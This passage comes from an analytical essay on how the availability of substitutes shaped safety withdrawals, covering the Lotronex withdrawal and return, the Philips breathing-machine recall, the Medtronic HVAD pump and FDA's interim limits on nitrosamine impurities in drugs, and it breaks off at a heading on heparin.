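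The FDA approved Glaxo Wellcome's Lotronex (alosetron) on 9 February 2000 for women whose irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) mainly caused diarrhoea. The drug slows the passage of stools through the bowel. In some women it caused ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine, or constipation severe enough to block or rupture the bowel.

Cases appeared almost at once, and by June eight women had developed ischaemic colitis and seven had serious complications of constipation, according to *Lotronex and the FDA* (Horton, 2001), a commentary in The Lancet. The FDA kept the drug on sale with a guide that would tell patients to stop taking it if their abdominal pain increased. Some of its scientists objected that abdominal pain is a main symptom of IBS, so neither patients nor doctors could use it as a warning.

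By 10 November FDA had received 70 reports, 49 of ischaemic colitis and 21 of severe constipation. Relias Media's *Alosetron tablets removed from market* reports that ten patients had needed surgery and three had died, and that FDA knew of two more deaths from other causes among users. An internal memo that month concluded that early warning of the worst effects was not feasible and that no risk management plan would prevent further deaths.

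Senior officials still looked for a way to keep Lotronex available. Woodcock (2000) wrote in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that FDA had offered restricted distribution so that severely affected patients could continue taking it under close monitoring. Glaxo Wellcome chose to withdraw the drug instead, on 28 November.

The claim about substitutes predicts FDA's offer fairly well, but not the outcome. The company made the final decision and gave patients no phase-out, although they needed one more than Vioxx's users did. Pink Sheet found that early members of a new class tend to survive longer after a safety signal, but Lotronex, which was one, left the market about nine months after approval.

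### The campaign and the return

Patients began writing to FDA almost immediately, saying that no other treatment had helped them and that their lives were much worse without Lotronex. The manufacturer, by now merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), gave money to IBS support groups, which a spokeswoman said was for research and education. By June 2001 senior FDA officials were planning the drug's return, even though new evidence put the risk of a life-threatening complication far higher than the agency had thought when the drug was withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Moving to Revive Deadly Drug* (2001).

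Horton saw this as evidence that FDA's drug centre had become a servant of the industry. He accused officials of sidelining their own scientists and negotiating privately with GSK. The company denied having a back channel and said the meetings were mostly between scientific teams.

FDA's advisers recommended a restricted return for Lotronex in April 2002, and FDA (2002) approved it on 7 June. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), this was the first time the agency had let a drug withdrawn for safety reasons back on the market. FDA official Victor Raczkowski told reporters that there had been a lot of pressure not to approve the return, but that patients' demand was strong.

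The new terms limited Lotronex to women with severe IBS, mainly with diarrhoea, who had not been helped by conventional treatment. Fewer than 5% of IBS cases are severe, and only some of those mainly involve diarrhoea. Doctors had to enrol in a programme and attest that they could diagnose and manage the complications. Patients had to sign an agreement, and pharmacists checked the prescription for a sticker. FDA's answers to the public, *Lotronex Tablets (alosetron hydrochloride)*, gave the lack of alternatives as a main reason for bringing the drug back. FDA argued that the benefits outweighed the risks for women who had exhausted every other therapy.

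Under the decision rule, this was an exemption, because FDA kept the drug from most patients but allowed it for those with no substitute. FDA could identify the women who needed the drug most, but not those most likely to have complications, because it knew of no risk factors for them. It estimated that about 1 woman in 350 would develop ischaemic colitis within six months, and it accepted that some patients might die.

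Wolfe and Stolley, in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, had urged the advisers to reject the plan. Paul Stolley, an epidemiologist, had co-written an FDA memo arguing for withdrawal in November 2000. They argued mainly that patients would lose little without the drug. Across 27 trials of IBS treatments, a median of 47% of patients improved on a placebo, about three times the extra improvement from the treatments. If B in the rule is that small, a lack of substitutes hardly matters. The high placebo response also makes the patients' letters weaker evidence, because a woman who improved on Lotronex could not know whether the drug was responsible.

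They also pointed out that the complications resemble the disease, so patients would notice them too late, and predicted that FDA would have to ban Lotronex again. Moynihan (2002), in *Alosetron*, reported that senior members of the advisory committee also warned of further deaths.

FDA replied that new trial data confirmed Lotronex's efficacy in women with debilitating symptoms, the group it expected to benefit most, and that an informed patient should make the final judgement. The critics also wanted some patients to have access. Wolfe proposed supplying Lotronex as an investigational drug, under research rules, as FDA had allowed for about 3,000 patients after it banned phenformin, but GSK declined. Much of the dispute was over how tightly to control access.

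Wolfe soon had some support for his view that an ordinary marketed drug could not be controlled well enough. *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* (Wolfe, 2004) cites GSK's own figures, in which 20% of patients in the programme did not meet all the criteria and 20% of prescribing doctors had not enrolled. Eight of 9,365 patients had developed ischaemic colitis, or 0.85 per 1,000, compared with 0.31 per 1,000 reported before the withdrawal. That comparison is weak because the programme required doctors to report cases. Both rates are far below the 5.5 per 1,000 in a large trial that followed women for 24 weeks, so reports probably missed most cases in both periods.

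FDA never banned Lotronex again. It loosened the restrictions in 2016 and ended the special programme in 2023, leaving the boxed warning in place. In its letter ending the programme, FDA cited stable reports of complications and a study of new users from 2016 to 2020 that found ischaemic colitis at about the rate on the label. Injuries continued, as the critics had predicted, but FDA did not respond as they had expected. Low use also limited the total harm. GSK was already complaining in 2004 that doctors prescribed too little of the drug.

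### What timing can prove

Rezulin was withdrawn soon after its rivals arrived, and their arrival may have caused the withdrawal, but other things changed in the same year. Reported liver failures more than doubled. The Los Angeles Times had been publishing articles on the deaths, which prompted the 1999 panel meeting. Inside FDA, Graham's faction was pressing for withdrawal, while Murray Lumpkin, a senior official, resisted it to the end, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The agency may also have been slow in general. Willman (2000), a reporter at the same newspaper, found that in the late 1990s FDA was the last to withdraw several drugs that European authorities had already banned.

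Officials' stated reasons are stronger evidence than dates, particularly when given in advance. Woodcock's explanation in March 2000 also served to justify the delay, so it deserves some suspicion. Jenkins had no withdrawal to justify in June 1999, and what he said then matches what FDA did nine months later. He had a reason to defend keeping Rezulin on sale, but he could have done that without mentioning Avandia.

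The rivals may also have influenced FDA by providing evidence about Rezulin. Until Avandia and Actos had been in use for some months, nobody could be sure that a glitazone could lower blood sugar without damaging the liver. Their record showed that the damage came from Rezulin itself and was not unavoidable with this class of drug. The dates alone do not show how much this evidence influenced FDA and how much the availability of replacements did.

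By the time Rezulin was withdrawn, both the supply of substitutes and the evidence of harm had changed. Seldane (terfenadine) is a clearer test of the effect of substitutes, because its known heart risk had not grown when Allegra arrived.

Like Lotronex, the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri left the market, in 2005, and returned, in 2006. Its patients also campaigned for access, according to Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients' voices can change drug approval* (2018). People with few alternatives have the most reason to campaign, so we cannot tell from these two cases whether the FDA responded to the shortage of alternatives or to the campaigns.

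A shortage of alternatives also cannot explain when Lotronex was withdrawn and brought back, because women with severe IBS had no satisfactory replacement in either November 2000 or June 2002. Between those dates, the company's willingness to accept restrictions, the amount of trial data and the strength of the campaign all changed. The shortage may explain why FDA wanted to keep the drug available throughout.

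Alternatives to Lotronex eventually arrived, and FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* cites them as a reason to relax control of the drug. With other approved treatments available, FDA did not expect more patients to start taking Lotronex. If substitutes drove withdrawals, these alternatives should have put Lotronex at risk, as Avandia and Actos had done for Rezulin.

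## Philips breathing devices, 2021: a recall with too few replacements

Vioxx users could switch to another painkiller straight away, while many Lotronex users had found nothing else that worked. People who relied on Philips breathing machines were in between, because other companies made machines that did the same job without the same fault but could not make enough of them.

### The machines and their foam

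Most of the recalled machines treated sleep apnoea, in which the airway collapses during sleep and breathing briefly stops, in some people hundreds of times a night. Untreated, it can lead to high blood pressure, heart attacks and accidents caused by sleepiness. A continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine keeps the airway open by steadily pumping air through a mask. A bilevel machine (BiPAP) uses a higher pressure when the patient breathes in and a lower one when they breathe out. The recall also covered ventilators, which assist or control breathing for people who cannot breathe well enough on their own.

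Philips had lined all of these machines with polyurethane foam to reduce noise. The foam could break down into particles that users might inhale or swallow, and it could give off harmful chemicals. Heat, humidity and ozone cleaners made this more likely. In its recall notice of 14 June 2021, Philips listed possible effects ranging from headache and irritation to cancer. It had received complaints about only 0.03% of devices in 2020 and knew of no deaths. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which represents sleep doctors, the company acknowledged that this rate might understate the problem, since users may not notice the particles or report them.

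The recall covered machines made between 2009 and April 2021. Philips first estimated that 3 to 4 million were affected and raised the figure to 5.5 million in August 2022, Business Recorder reported. Philips promised to replace the foam or the whole machine, intending to leave users with a working device. In July 2021 the FDA put the recall in its most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

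### Two instructions for the same foam

Philips told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines and to ask their doctor or equipment supplier about other treatment. It told anyone who wanted to continue "due to lack of alternatives" to ask a doctor whether the benefit outweighed the risk. But it told ventilator users not to stop or change their treatment before talking to a doctor, explaining that other ventilators might not exist for these patients or might be in very short supply.

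This is close to an ideal test of the claim about substitutes, because the same company made both decisions on the same day about the same defect. The result fits the claim, but the devices also differed in other ways. Stopping a ventilator could kill someone who needs life support, whereas the harm of untreated sleep apnoea usually builds up over time. Ventilator users could also fit a bacterial filter to catch some of the particles, though not the chemicals, while Philips advised against such filters on CPAP machines. In the decision rule, ventilators had a much higher benefit B and perhaps a lower harm H, as well as lower coverage.

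Regulators were more cautious than Philips about telling sleep apnoea patients to stop. FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021), issued on 30 June, advised them to decide with their doctor whether to stop, switch to an unaffected machine, keep using the recalled one if its benefits outweighed its risks, or try an alternative such as a mouthguard-like appliance or a different sleeping position. Two days later Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), warned that stopping suddenly could cause patients immediate harm.

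Doctors also objected to Philips's advice. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, was one of several organisations that pressed the company to change it, according to Belkora, Fields and colleagues (2023) in *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. Philips had adopted FDA's wording by 16 November, five months after it issued its instruction to stop.

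AASM advised doctors to prescribe an unaffected machine if they could. If they couldn't, they were to weigh how severe the patient's symptoms were, what other illnesses the patient had, and whether the patient did a job in which falling asleep would endanger others.

### Why rivals could not fill the gap

In almost all of the 140 countries where ResMed operated, it was the largest maker of these machines and Philips was the second largest. In August 2021, ResMed's chief executive, Mick Farrell, told investors that his company could not fill the whole gap left by the recall, because its machines needed chips and other electronic parts that were scarce worldwide (Refinitiv, *Q4 2021 Resmed Inc Earnings Call*, 2021). In October, he described negotiating with a manufacturer six steps up the supply chain. That manufacturer agreed to supply more, and ResMed then had to work with the five companies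 in between to make sure the extra parts reached ResMed (Refinitiv, *Q1 2022 Resmed Inc Earnings Call*, 2021).

The revenue ResMed gained from the recall between July and September 2021 was about a third of Philips's usual quarterly sales of sleep devices. ResMed estimated the gain at $80 million to $90 million, and an analyst cited by PlasticsToday (2021) estimated that Philips's sleep devices had brought in about $1.1 billion in 2019, or $275 million a quarter. The comparison is crude because the two companies' prices differed and the figures are two years apart. It also overstates how much of the need ResMed met, because Philips's usual sales went mostly to new patients, whereas after the recall millions of existing users needed a machine as well.

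Philips had its own substitute, the DreamStation 2, which did not contain the faulty foam. Terfenadine's maker also owned the replacement for its drug, and that withdrawal went fairly smoothly, but Philips had too few of the new machines. It increased production and used the output for people with recalled devices, so it stopped taking orders for new sleep therapy systems, Medical Device Network reported. A year after the recall, Eric Mongeau, a sales director at the US equipment supplier Aeroflow, told Managed Healthcare Executive that half the volume in the supply chain had gone.

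Replacements came more slowly than Philips had expected. In July 2021 it estimated that it would need at least 9 to 12 months, but in August 2022 it was only about halfway through and hoped to finish by December. ResMed had a 12-month backlog around the same time, according to MedTech Dive. Medical Design Sourcing reported that about a year and a half after the recall, some patients abroad were still waiting up to 12 weeks for a CPAP machine. The TGA wrote in January 2024 that the recall was nearing its end in Australia, where most devices had been replaced or refunded.

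Manufacturers could increase supply by offering a slightly worse product. ResMed redesigned one of its machines to work without the scarce cellular chip. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that a rival of Philips similarly went back to selling machines that store data on a memory card. Suppliers could no longer monitor patients remotely and step in early when someone was struggling with the treatment.

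Regulation limited supply too. Mongeau said that dozens of manufacturers sold such machines in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the US because of barriers to entry. His company had asked FDA for an emergency authorisation like those that had brought in extra ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Medical societies also asked the US government to give medical devices priority for chips, according to CHEST's *Chip shortages threaten diminished supply of CPAP machines* (2022). The supply of replacements therefore depended partly on decisions that governments could change, as well as on how fast factories could work.

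For some patients, a machine from another manufacturer was not an adequate replacement. According to *Switch of Nocturnal Non-Invasive Positive Pressure Ventilation (NPPV) in Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, doctors could easily switch patients on simple CPAP or BiPAP, but generally do not consider automatic BiPAP machines interchangeable.

### Rationing the replacements

Because there were too few machines, companies had to decide who would get one first. Philips replaced devices in the order users registered them, while ResMed gave priority to the sickest patients.

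VHA had to plan for 725,145 veterans with recalled devices and expected a shortage of devices from all manufacturers to last one to two years. Its ethics staff considered allocating replacements on a first-come, first-served basis, by lottery, or by clinical need, and VHA chose clinical need. The top tier was for patients whose recalled machine seemed most dangerous to them, including people whose symptoms had begun while they were using it and people whose machine was more than five years old, had visible particles, or had been cleaned with ozone or ultraviolet light. People with moderate to severe apnoea and other illnesses but no such symptoms came next, and people with mild apnoea came last.

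This ranking is sensible because it gives the few available machines to the people for whom continuing to use a recalled one is most harmful. It depends on information that only the patient has, so VHA invited veterans to appointments instead of relying on their records. Belkora and colleagues did not evaluate whether the scheme worked, but they recommended that health systems stockpile devices and write contracts that require manufacturers to keep supplying the patients in greatest need.

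### What patients did

In September 2021, many US patients had to choose between going without treatment, paying about $1,000 for a new machine, and continuing to use the recalled one, according to *Sleep apnea patients struggle as common CPAP machine is recalled* (Thompson, 2021). Two studies estimate how patients chose, and their results are quite different.

Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 sleep clinicians between June and November 2022 for *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea*. The clinicians reported that about 60% of their patients had kept using the recalled device, 27% had stopped treatment, and more than a third were still waiting for a replacement. Of the clinicians, 62% had recommended that patients continue and only 9% had encouraged them to stop. These figures are clinicians' impressions from a small sample, not patient records,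 and they probably miss people who gave up treatment without telling anyone.

*Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026) reported the results of the other study, which used data on nightly use from 368 patients of Austin Health, an Australian hospital service. Average use fell from 5.56 hours a night to 4.23 in the six months after the TGA's notice. About 76% of patients used their machine less and 23% used it more. Of those who cut down, 6.1% stopped completely, which is about 17 people, or under 5% of the whole group.

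The patients belonged to a subsidised programme for people on low incomes, which then supplied only Philips machines, and none could afford to buy or hire another. With no substitute, nearly all kept using the recalled machine, though for fewer hours. Surveys that count only who continued and who stopped would not show this reduction. Average use stayed above four hours a night, the level doctors generally consider adequate, but the benefit appears to grow with every extra hour.

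The study had no comparison group and the drop happened during the pandemic, so the recall may not explain all of it. The study also included only patients with usable data from both periods, which may have left out some who stopped early. But within the group, patients who cut down tended to have milder apnoea, and those who increased their use had more severe disease. People with more to lose from stopping were less willing to stop, as the decision rule would recommend.

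Namen's *Inequity regarding Disbursement of Refurbished/Replacement Positive Airway devices* reports a survey of 427 AASM members, who said the cost of alternatives had created inequity in access to them. About 55% had seen patients' health suffer. Members who had seen problems may have been more likely to reply, so the figure doesn't show how common harm was among patients.

### Was it reasonable to keep using the machines?

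While waiting for a replacement, a patient has zero coverage, so the decision depends on whether B exceeds H. Using the recalled machine is reasonable if treatment does more good during the wait than the foam does harm.

The evidence that CPAP helps people with serious apnoea is fairly strong. A doctor's column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) cited a French study of 88,000 patients, in which those who continued CPAP had a 35% lower risk of dying than those who stopped. People who persist with a treatment may be healthier or more careful in other ways, so CPAP itself probably explains only part of the difference.

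The harm was harder to judge because the reports FDA received do not show that the foam caused a death or injury. By the end of April 2022, FDA had received more than 21,000 reports linked to the foam, including 124 of deaths, according to Hayes. The total passed 69,000 by August, including 168 reports of deaths, and later reached 90,000, including 260. Publicity about the recall probably prompted many of the reports, so their rapid growth isn't evidence that the machines were becoming more dangerous.

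Philips's tests were more reassuring. In July 2021 it announced that most of the particles were too large to travel deep into the lungs and that the two worrying chemicals faded within days of first use. But it had measured the chemicals by running new machines for a week, which reveals little about foam that had been breaking down for years. In June 2022 the company, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, said it did not expect long-term health consequences. Some outside evidence also supports this. *There Was Something in the Air*, a report that associates one patient's lung disease with degraded foam, nonetheless states that cancer did not become more common among users.

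By August 2022, Philips and FDA were both advising high-risk patients to use their existing machine until a replacement arrived. The doctor writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer still saw many patients who weren't using theirs. News reports had reached many patients before medical advice did, and Philips had first told patients to stop using the machines.

Continued use was therefore reasonable for people with severe apnoea, even given what doctors knew in 2021. The case for it is less clear for people with mild apnoea, who had less to lose by stopping and could try sleeping on their side or using an oral appliance. Continued use was also riskier for anyone whose machine was old or had been cleaned with ozone. Patients varied too much for a single instruction to suit them all, whether to stop, as Philips told them, or to continue.

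### The HVAD heart pump

Eleven days before the Philips recall, Medtronic (2021) stopped selling its HVAD system, an implanted pump that helps the heart circulate blood in people with advanced heart failure. Some patients rely on the pump while they wait for a transplant, and others keep it for life. FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) attributed the decision to a higher risk of death and neurological complications, and to the danger that the pump would stop and fail to restart. Medtronic had received more than 100 complaints of pumps that restarted late or not at all, including 14 deaths and 13 cases in which surgeons had to remove the pump, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA alerts healthcare providers to stop Medtronic Implants of certain HVAD systems*.

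Medtronic told doctors to stop implanting its HVAD pump immediately and use another. The obvious candidate was the HeartMate 3, made by its competitor Abbott, and Medtronic worked with Abbott to help keep alternatives available (Brusco, 2021). The HeartMate 3 also had better trial results. *Five-Year Outcome After Continuous Flow LVAD* notes that the HVAD had proved no worse than an older type of pump, while the HeartMate 3 had proved better than a pump of that type in both survival and complications.

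The HeartMate 3 could not replace the HVAD equally well for everyone. *Use of Intracorporeal Durable LVAD Support in Children* reports that it was readily available for children, but *Recent Developments in Ventricular Assist Device Therapy* calls the loss of the HVAD substantial, partly because of the HVAD's small size. Surgeons had also used the HVAD to support the right side of the heart, and they have to modify the HeartMate 3 for that purpose. Most future patients still had a good option after the ban on new HVAD implants.

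About 4,000 people worldwide, half of them in the US, already had an HVAD. Medtronic and the FDA advised against removing pumps that were working properly and left individual decisions to doctors and patients, who had to consider the risk of surgery. Hospitals kept the spare equipment these patients needed, and Medtronic set up a support programme. Hundreds of patients still had the pump when *Five-Year Outcome After Continuous Flow LVAD* was written.

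### New users and existing users

The HVAD case shows why new and existing users need separate decisions. A new patient needs an operation whichever pump the surgeon chooses, but an existing patient would need a second major operation to switch to the HeartMate 3. The switching cost K is therefore far higher for existing patients, even though the substitute is the same.

With the earlier invented figures of B = 10, H = 4 and A = 9, and assuming everyone can get the substitute, a new patient with K = 0 loses 1 unit by not getting the old product and avoids a harm of 4. An existing patient with K = 8 would lose 10 − (9 − 8) = 9 units to avoid the same harm. Under the same rule, it is therefore better to end sales and leave working pumps in place. This was probably the right result, though it would look like a failed withdrawal if only the removal of existing pumps were counted.

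Switching to another bedside machine was a modest burden for most existing Philips users, involving a prescription, new settings and perhaps some expense, but no surgery. The shortage kept people on the old machines. It also harmed new patients, who had no machine at all and had to compete with existing users for ResMed's limited output because Philips had stopped serving them. The surveys of clinicians and the Austin Health study both covered people who already owned a Philips machine, so they do not show how many newly diagnosed patients waited or gave up on treatment.

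Stopping sales is therefore easy only when new users can get a suitable alternative. Otherwise, it shifts the burden from people who already have the product to people who need it but don't have it yet. These patients are less likely to protest, because they do not yet know what they are missing.

### A recall that only partly happened

Doctors and patients mostly wanted replacements sooner, and nobody campaigned to keep the foam in the machines. Doctors and patients did resist the instruction to stop treatment in the meantime, and Philips dropped it. Philips announced the recall all at once and sales to new customers ended quickly, but removing the old machines took years because Philips could do so only as fast as replacements arrived.

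Philips knew when it announced the recall that some users had no alternative, and it went ahead anyway. The shortage of replacements therefore explains the delay better than it explains the decision to recall. This counts against the claim that substitutes decide whether a company acts, but supports the narrower claim that they affect how quickly users give the product up.

In 2024 Philips agreed to a consent decree, a legal settlement with the US government, that barred it from selling CPAP and BiPAP machines in the US until it met a list of requirements, according to AASM. By then the supply of other machines had partly recovered and new manufacturers had entered the market, although AASM noted that equipment suppliers had sometimes turned to makers whose quality controls were unclear. In a survey four years after the recall, 36% of CPAP prescribers said they had last changed their main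 brand three to five years earlier, and three-quarters of those had switched because of the recall, Roy reported in Sleep Review.

The decree let Philips go on servicing machines already in use. Philips chose to permanently stop selling some products in the US, including hospital ventilators and a machine that sleep laboratories use to find the right air pressure for each patient. It stopped selling that machine in January 2024 but will support it until January 2029. Some laboratories were still using theirs because they could find few alternatives.

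## Contaminated medicines and infant formula: the same hazard, different decisions

Philips gave opposite advice about the same foam on the same day, partly because ventilator users had fewer alternatives than CPAP users. Contamination allows similar comparisons, because the same impurity, or closely related ones, can occur in several products that a single regulator has to decide about, only some of which are easy to replace. But the amount of the contaminant and the length of exposure usually differ between products, so both have to be checked before drawing conclusions from the comparison.

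### How much of a carcinogen is acceptable

From 2018 onwards, regulators found nitrosamines in a series of medicines. These chemicals occur in small amounts in water, cured meat and grilled food, and they can form in a medicine during manufacture or storage. Some of them probably cause cancer in humans. The first medicine affected was valsartan, which treats high blood pressure and heart failure. In July 2018 the FDA announced recalls of valsartan that contained the nitrosamine N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). The agency believed the impurity came from changes in how the Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai, made the active ingredient.

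FDA judges these impurities against an acceptable intake, which is the daily amount that would cause about one extra cancer among 100,000 people who took it for 70 years. For NDMA this is 96 nanograms (ng, billionths of a gram) a day. A pound of bacon contains more than 300 ng. The limit for a drug, in parts per million (ppm), is the acceptable intake in nanograms divided by the drug's maximum daily dose in milligrams. Patients take up to 320 mg of valsartan a day, so its limit is 0.3 ppm. The limit for losartan, a drug of the same class with a maximum daily dose of 100 mg, is 0.96 ppm.

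If cancer risk rises in proportion to the total amount a person swallows, then

extra cancers per 100,000 people = (d / a) × (t / 70)

where d is the daily intake, a is the acceptable intake and t is the number of years of exposure. Someone who takes ten times the limit for six months has an extra risk of 10 × 0.5 / 70, or about 0.07 per 100,000. A short period above the limit is therefore much less dangerous than it sounds.

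The limits are uncertain. FDA based the NDMA limit on studies of animals given far larger doses than any patient received. For several of the other impurities, it had no cancer data and relied on data from related chemicals.

### Seven medicines

When FDA expected a shortage, it sometimes told manufacturers that it would not object if they temporarily sold a drug with more of the impurity than its limits allowed.

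| Drug and date | Limit at the time | Level temporarily accepted | Multiple of limit | FDA's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valsartan, July 2018 | 96 ng a day (0.3 ppm) | None | – | Recalled batches exceeded the acceptable level |
| Losartan, March 2019 | 0.96 ppm | 9.82 ppm | 10 | Keep up supply while makers changed their processes |
| Ranitidine, April 2020 | 96 ng a day | None | – | The impurity increases in storage, and other drugs do not carry the same risk |
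| Rifampin, August 2020 | 0.16 ppm | 5 ppm | 31 | Going without a tuberculosis drug is more dangerous |
| Rifapentine, August and October 2020 | 0.1 ppm | 14 ppm, then 20 ppm | 140, then 200 | Same as rifampin |
| Varenicline, July 2021 | 37 ng a day | 185 ng a day | 5 | Keep up supply, with minimal added cancer risk |
| Sitagliptin, August 2022 | 37 ng a day | 246.7 ng a day | 7 | Avoid a shortage and a gap in treatment |

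*Multiples are calculated from the limits and accepted levels, and rounded.*

The table appears to support the claim about substitutes. When FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac, it named five other heartburn drugs in which its tests had found no NDMA. Rifampin and rifapentine treat tuberculosis, which can kill. FDA (2020) said that the risk of not taking them outweighed any potential risk from the impurities. Massachusetts DPH, the state's public health department, told doctors that the two drugs' importance to public health was the reason FDA was not recalling them.

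But valsartan and ranitidine also differed from the other five drugs in how dangerous they were or how well manufacturers could control the impurity.

The valsartan was far more contaminated than the losartan. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. That is 12.5 cases per 100,000 people, and the risk formula implies an intake of around 21,000 ng a day, more than 200 times the limit. Six months on losartan at the highest level FDA accepted would add about 0.07 cases per 100,000. The worst valsartan was roughly 170 times as risky as the worst losartan FDA knowingly allowed, partly because patients had taken it for longer. Differences in H, the harm in the decision rule, could explain both decisions even if substitutes played no part.

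Ranitidine was different because the amount of NDMA in it grew as the drug aged, and grew faster in the heat. Many of the samples FDA tested contained acceptable amounts, but a tablet that was within the limit at the factory could exceed it by the time a patient took it. An interim limit would not have worked, because nobody could know how each packet had been stored. Ranitidine might have had to be withdrawn even if patients had had fewer alternatives, although the decision would then have been much harder for FDA.

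The same reasoning explains why ranitidine could return. FDA (2025) approved a reformulated version in November 2025, after five years off the market. Heartburn patients had plenty of other drugs by then. Having alternatives had helped to keep Bextra off the market, but it did not keep ranitidine off because the manufacturer had dealt with the fault.

### One drug, two rules

Comparisons within a single drug are better evidence, since the impurity is then the same.

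Losartan is the best example. On 28 February 2019, its US distributor Camber recalled 87 lots because they contained more than 0.96 ppm of a nitrosamine called NMBA. Torrent, a manufacturer, recalled 114 more lots the next day under the same limit. On 20 March, FDA said it would not object to certain manufacturers selling losartan with up to 9.82 ppm, about ten times the earlier limit. Teva and Vivimed also recalled losartan that spring, but only lots above the new level.

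FDA feared a shortage of these drugs. In early 2019 its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and Janet Woodcock had said that valsartan was already in shortage and that other products might soon follow, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA expected manufacturers to restore the supply of clean losartan in about six months and calculated that the higher level would not meaningfully change cancer risk over that time. The same calculation would have justified leniency for almost any drug, including those that were easy to replace, but FDA used it where it expected a shortage.

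Valsartan fits this pattern less well. On 1 March 2019, when the drug was already scarce, Aurobindo recalled another 38 lots for exceeding the ordinary limit on a related impurity, NDEA. FDA may have given no extra allowance because it considers NDEA more potent than NDMA or NMBA. It may also have thought it more useful to protect the supply of losartan, one of the drugs valsartan patients were switching to.

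FDA's advice on rifampin depended on what the patient was taking it for. FDA told patients taking the drug for serious infections other than tuberculosis to ask whether they could take something else. It did not suggest this to tuberculosis patients. The drug and the impurity were the same in both cases, so the difference in advice must come from the diseases and the alternatives available for them.

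FDA relaxed its limit on an impurity in varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, and restored it once supply recovered. In early July 2021 Pfizer, which sold the drug as Chantix, recalled nine lots, but only from warehouses. FDA wanted it to recall tablets from patients too. Two weeks later the agency accepted five times the ordinary limit of 37 ng a day and allowed the manufacturer Apotex to bring in tablets from Canada. In September Pfizer recalled every lot, pointing out that other suppliers now had US approval. In May 2022 FDA went back to the ordinary limit. The impurity was no more hazardous than it had been in July 2021, but manufacturers could now meet the limit and still supply the market.

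In July 2021, FDA said that the benefits of stopping smoking outweighed the cancer risk from the impurity, and also that the recalled tablets posed an unnecessary risk. Both can be true only if patients could get the benefit some other way, because a risk worth taking when there is no alternative becomes unnecessary once a cleaner version is available.

But Pfizer's tablets were probably more contaminated than those FDA allowed. A note from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2021) reported 150 to 470 ng per tablet in some lots. The maximum dose is two 1 mg tablets a day, so a patient could have swallowed several times the interim daily limit of 185 ng. Changing supplier therefore reduced exposure as well as maintaining the supply.

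### When the other drugs have the same problem

Sitagliptin is a harder case for the claim because it treats type 2 diabetes, for which doctors have many other drugs. FDA (2022) still accepted nearly seven times the limit, warning that stopping the drug without consulting a health professional could be dangerous. FDA seems to have been protecting patients' established treatment. In the decision rule, this concerns the switching cost K and the trouble that millions of unplanned prescription changes would cause.

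FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* currently lists nine temporary exceptions, five of them for antidepressants, including fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft). FDA accepts 7,200 ng a day of fluoxetine's impurity, 72 times the ordinary limit. It is probably considering more than whether another antidepressant exists. Several of the obvious alternatives have an impurity of their own, so enforcing every limit at once could leave doctors with few drugs to switch their patients to. Changing antidepressants can also take weeks and may bring withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

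Heartburn patients faced a smaller version of this problem. Nizatidine, a close relative of ranitidine, was also contaminated with NDMA and was recalled in January 2020, three months before ranitidine's withdrawal, according to FDA's *SBIA Nitrosamine Webinar Oct 2020* (2020). FDA did not include nizatidine among the five alternatives it suggested.

Temporary exceptions can last for years. FDA's slides describe interim limits as a way to prevent shortages, not a permanent solution. But rifampin has had an interim limit since 2020, and FDA does not plan to reassess it until August 2027. Manufacturers have less reason to fix the problem quickly when they can keep selling the drug. FDA can also shorten an exception if the risk of a shortage passes, as it did with varenicline.

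Leniency may have done patients very little harm, because FDA has since decided that some of the original limits were too strict. The limit for varenicline's impurity is now 400 ng a day, more than twice the level FDA allowed as an emergency exception in 2021. The limit for NMBA has risen from 96 to 1,500 ng a day, so the losartan that FDA tolerated in 2019, with up to 982 ng a day, would now be within the ordinary limit. Some of the lots that Camber and Torrent recalled might be too. But the limit for sitagliptin's impurity rose to only 100 ng, well below the temporary level, and the exception for rifampin is still more than seven times the new limit of 400 ng. FDA could not have known in advance whether later evidence would support higher or lower limits.

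### What happened to valsartan patients

Throughout the recalls, FDA told patients to keep taking their contaminated blood pressure tablets until a pharmacist or doctor gave them a replacement. Untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of heart attack and stroke much sooner than NDMA could cause cancer. Pharmacists could often supply valsartan from an unaffected batch, and doctors could prescribe another drug of the same class.

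Canada's recalls also began in July 2018. *Population Impact of Generic Valsartan Recall* (Jackevicius, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) used health records from Ontario to track about 55,000 patients who had been taking the affected tablets. Within three months, about 90% had moved to another blood pressure drug. In the first month after the recalls, the share who went to an emergency department with high blood pressure rose from 0.11% to 0.17%.

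That is a relative increase of 55%, but only about 33 extra visits. Some of those patients may have gone because the news had frightened them, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. FDA's worst-case cancer risk of one in 8,000 would mean about seven extra cancers among 55,000 people over their lifetimes. The true number was probably lower, since few patients would have taken the highest dose of the most contaminated tablets for four years. FDA judged the risk to individual valsartan patients to be very low.

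These figures show that switching does some harm even when nearly everyone can get a cheap and familiar substitute. They do not settle whether the recall did more good than harm, because cancers and emergency visits are not equivalent. The 10% who did not switch are more worrying if they stopped treatment altogether.

### Heparin, 2008: waiting for a second supplier

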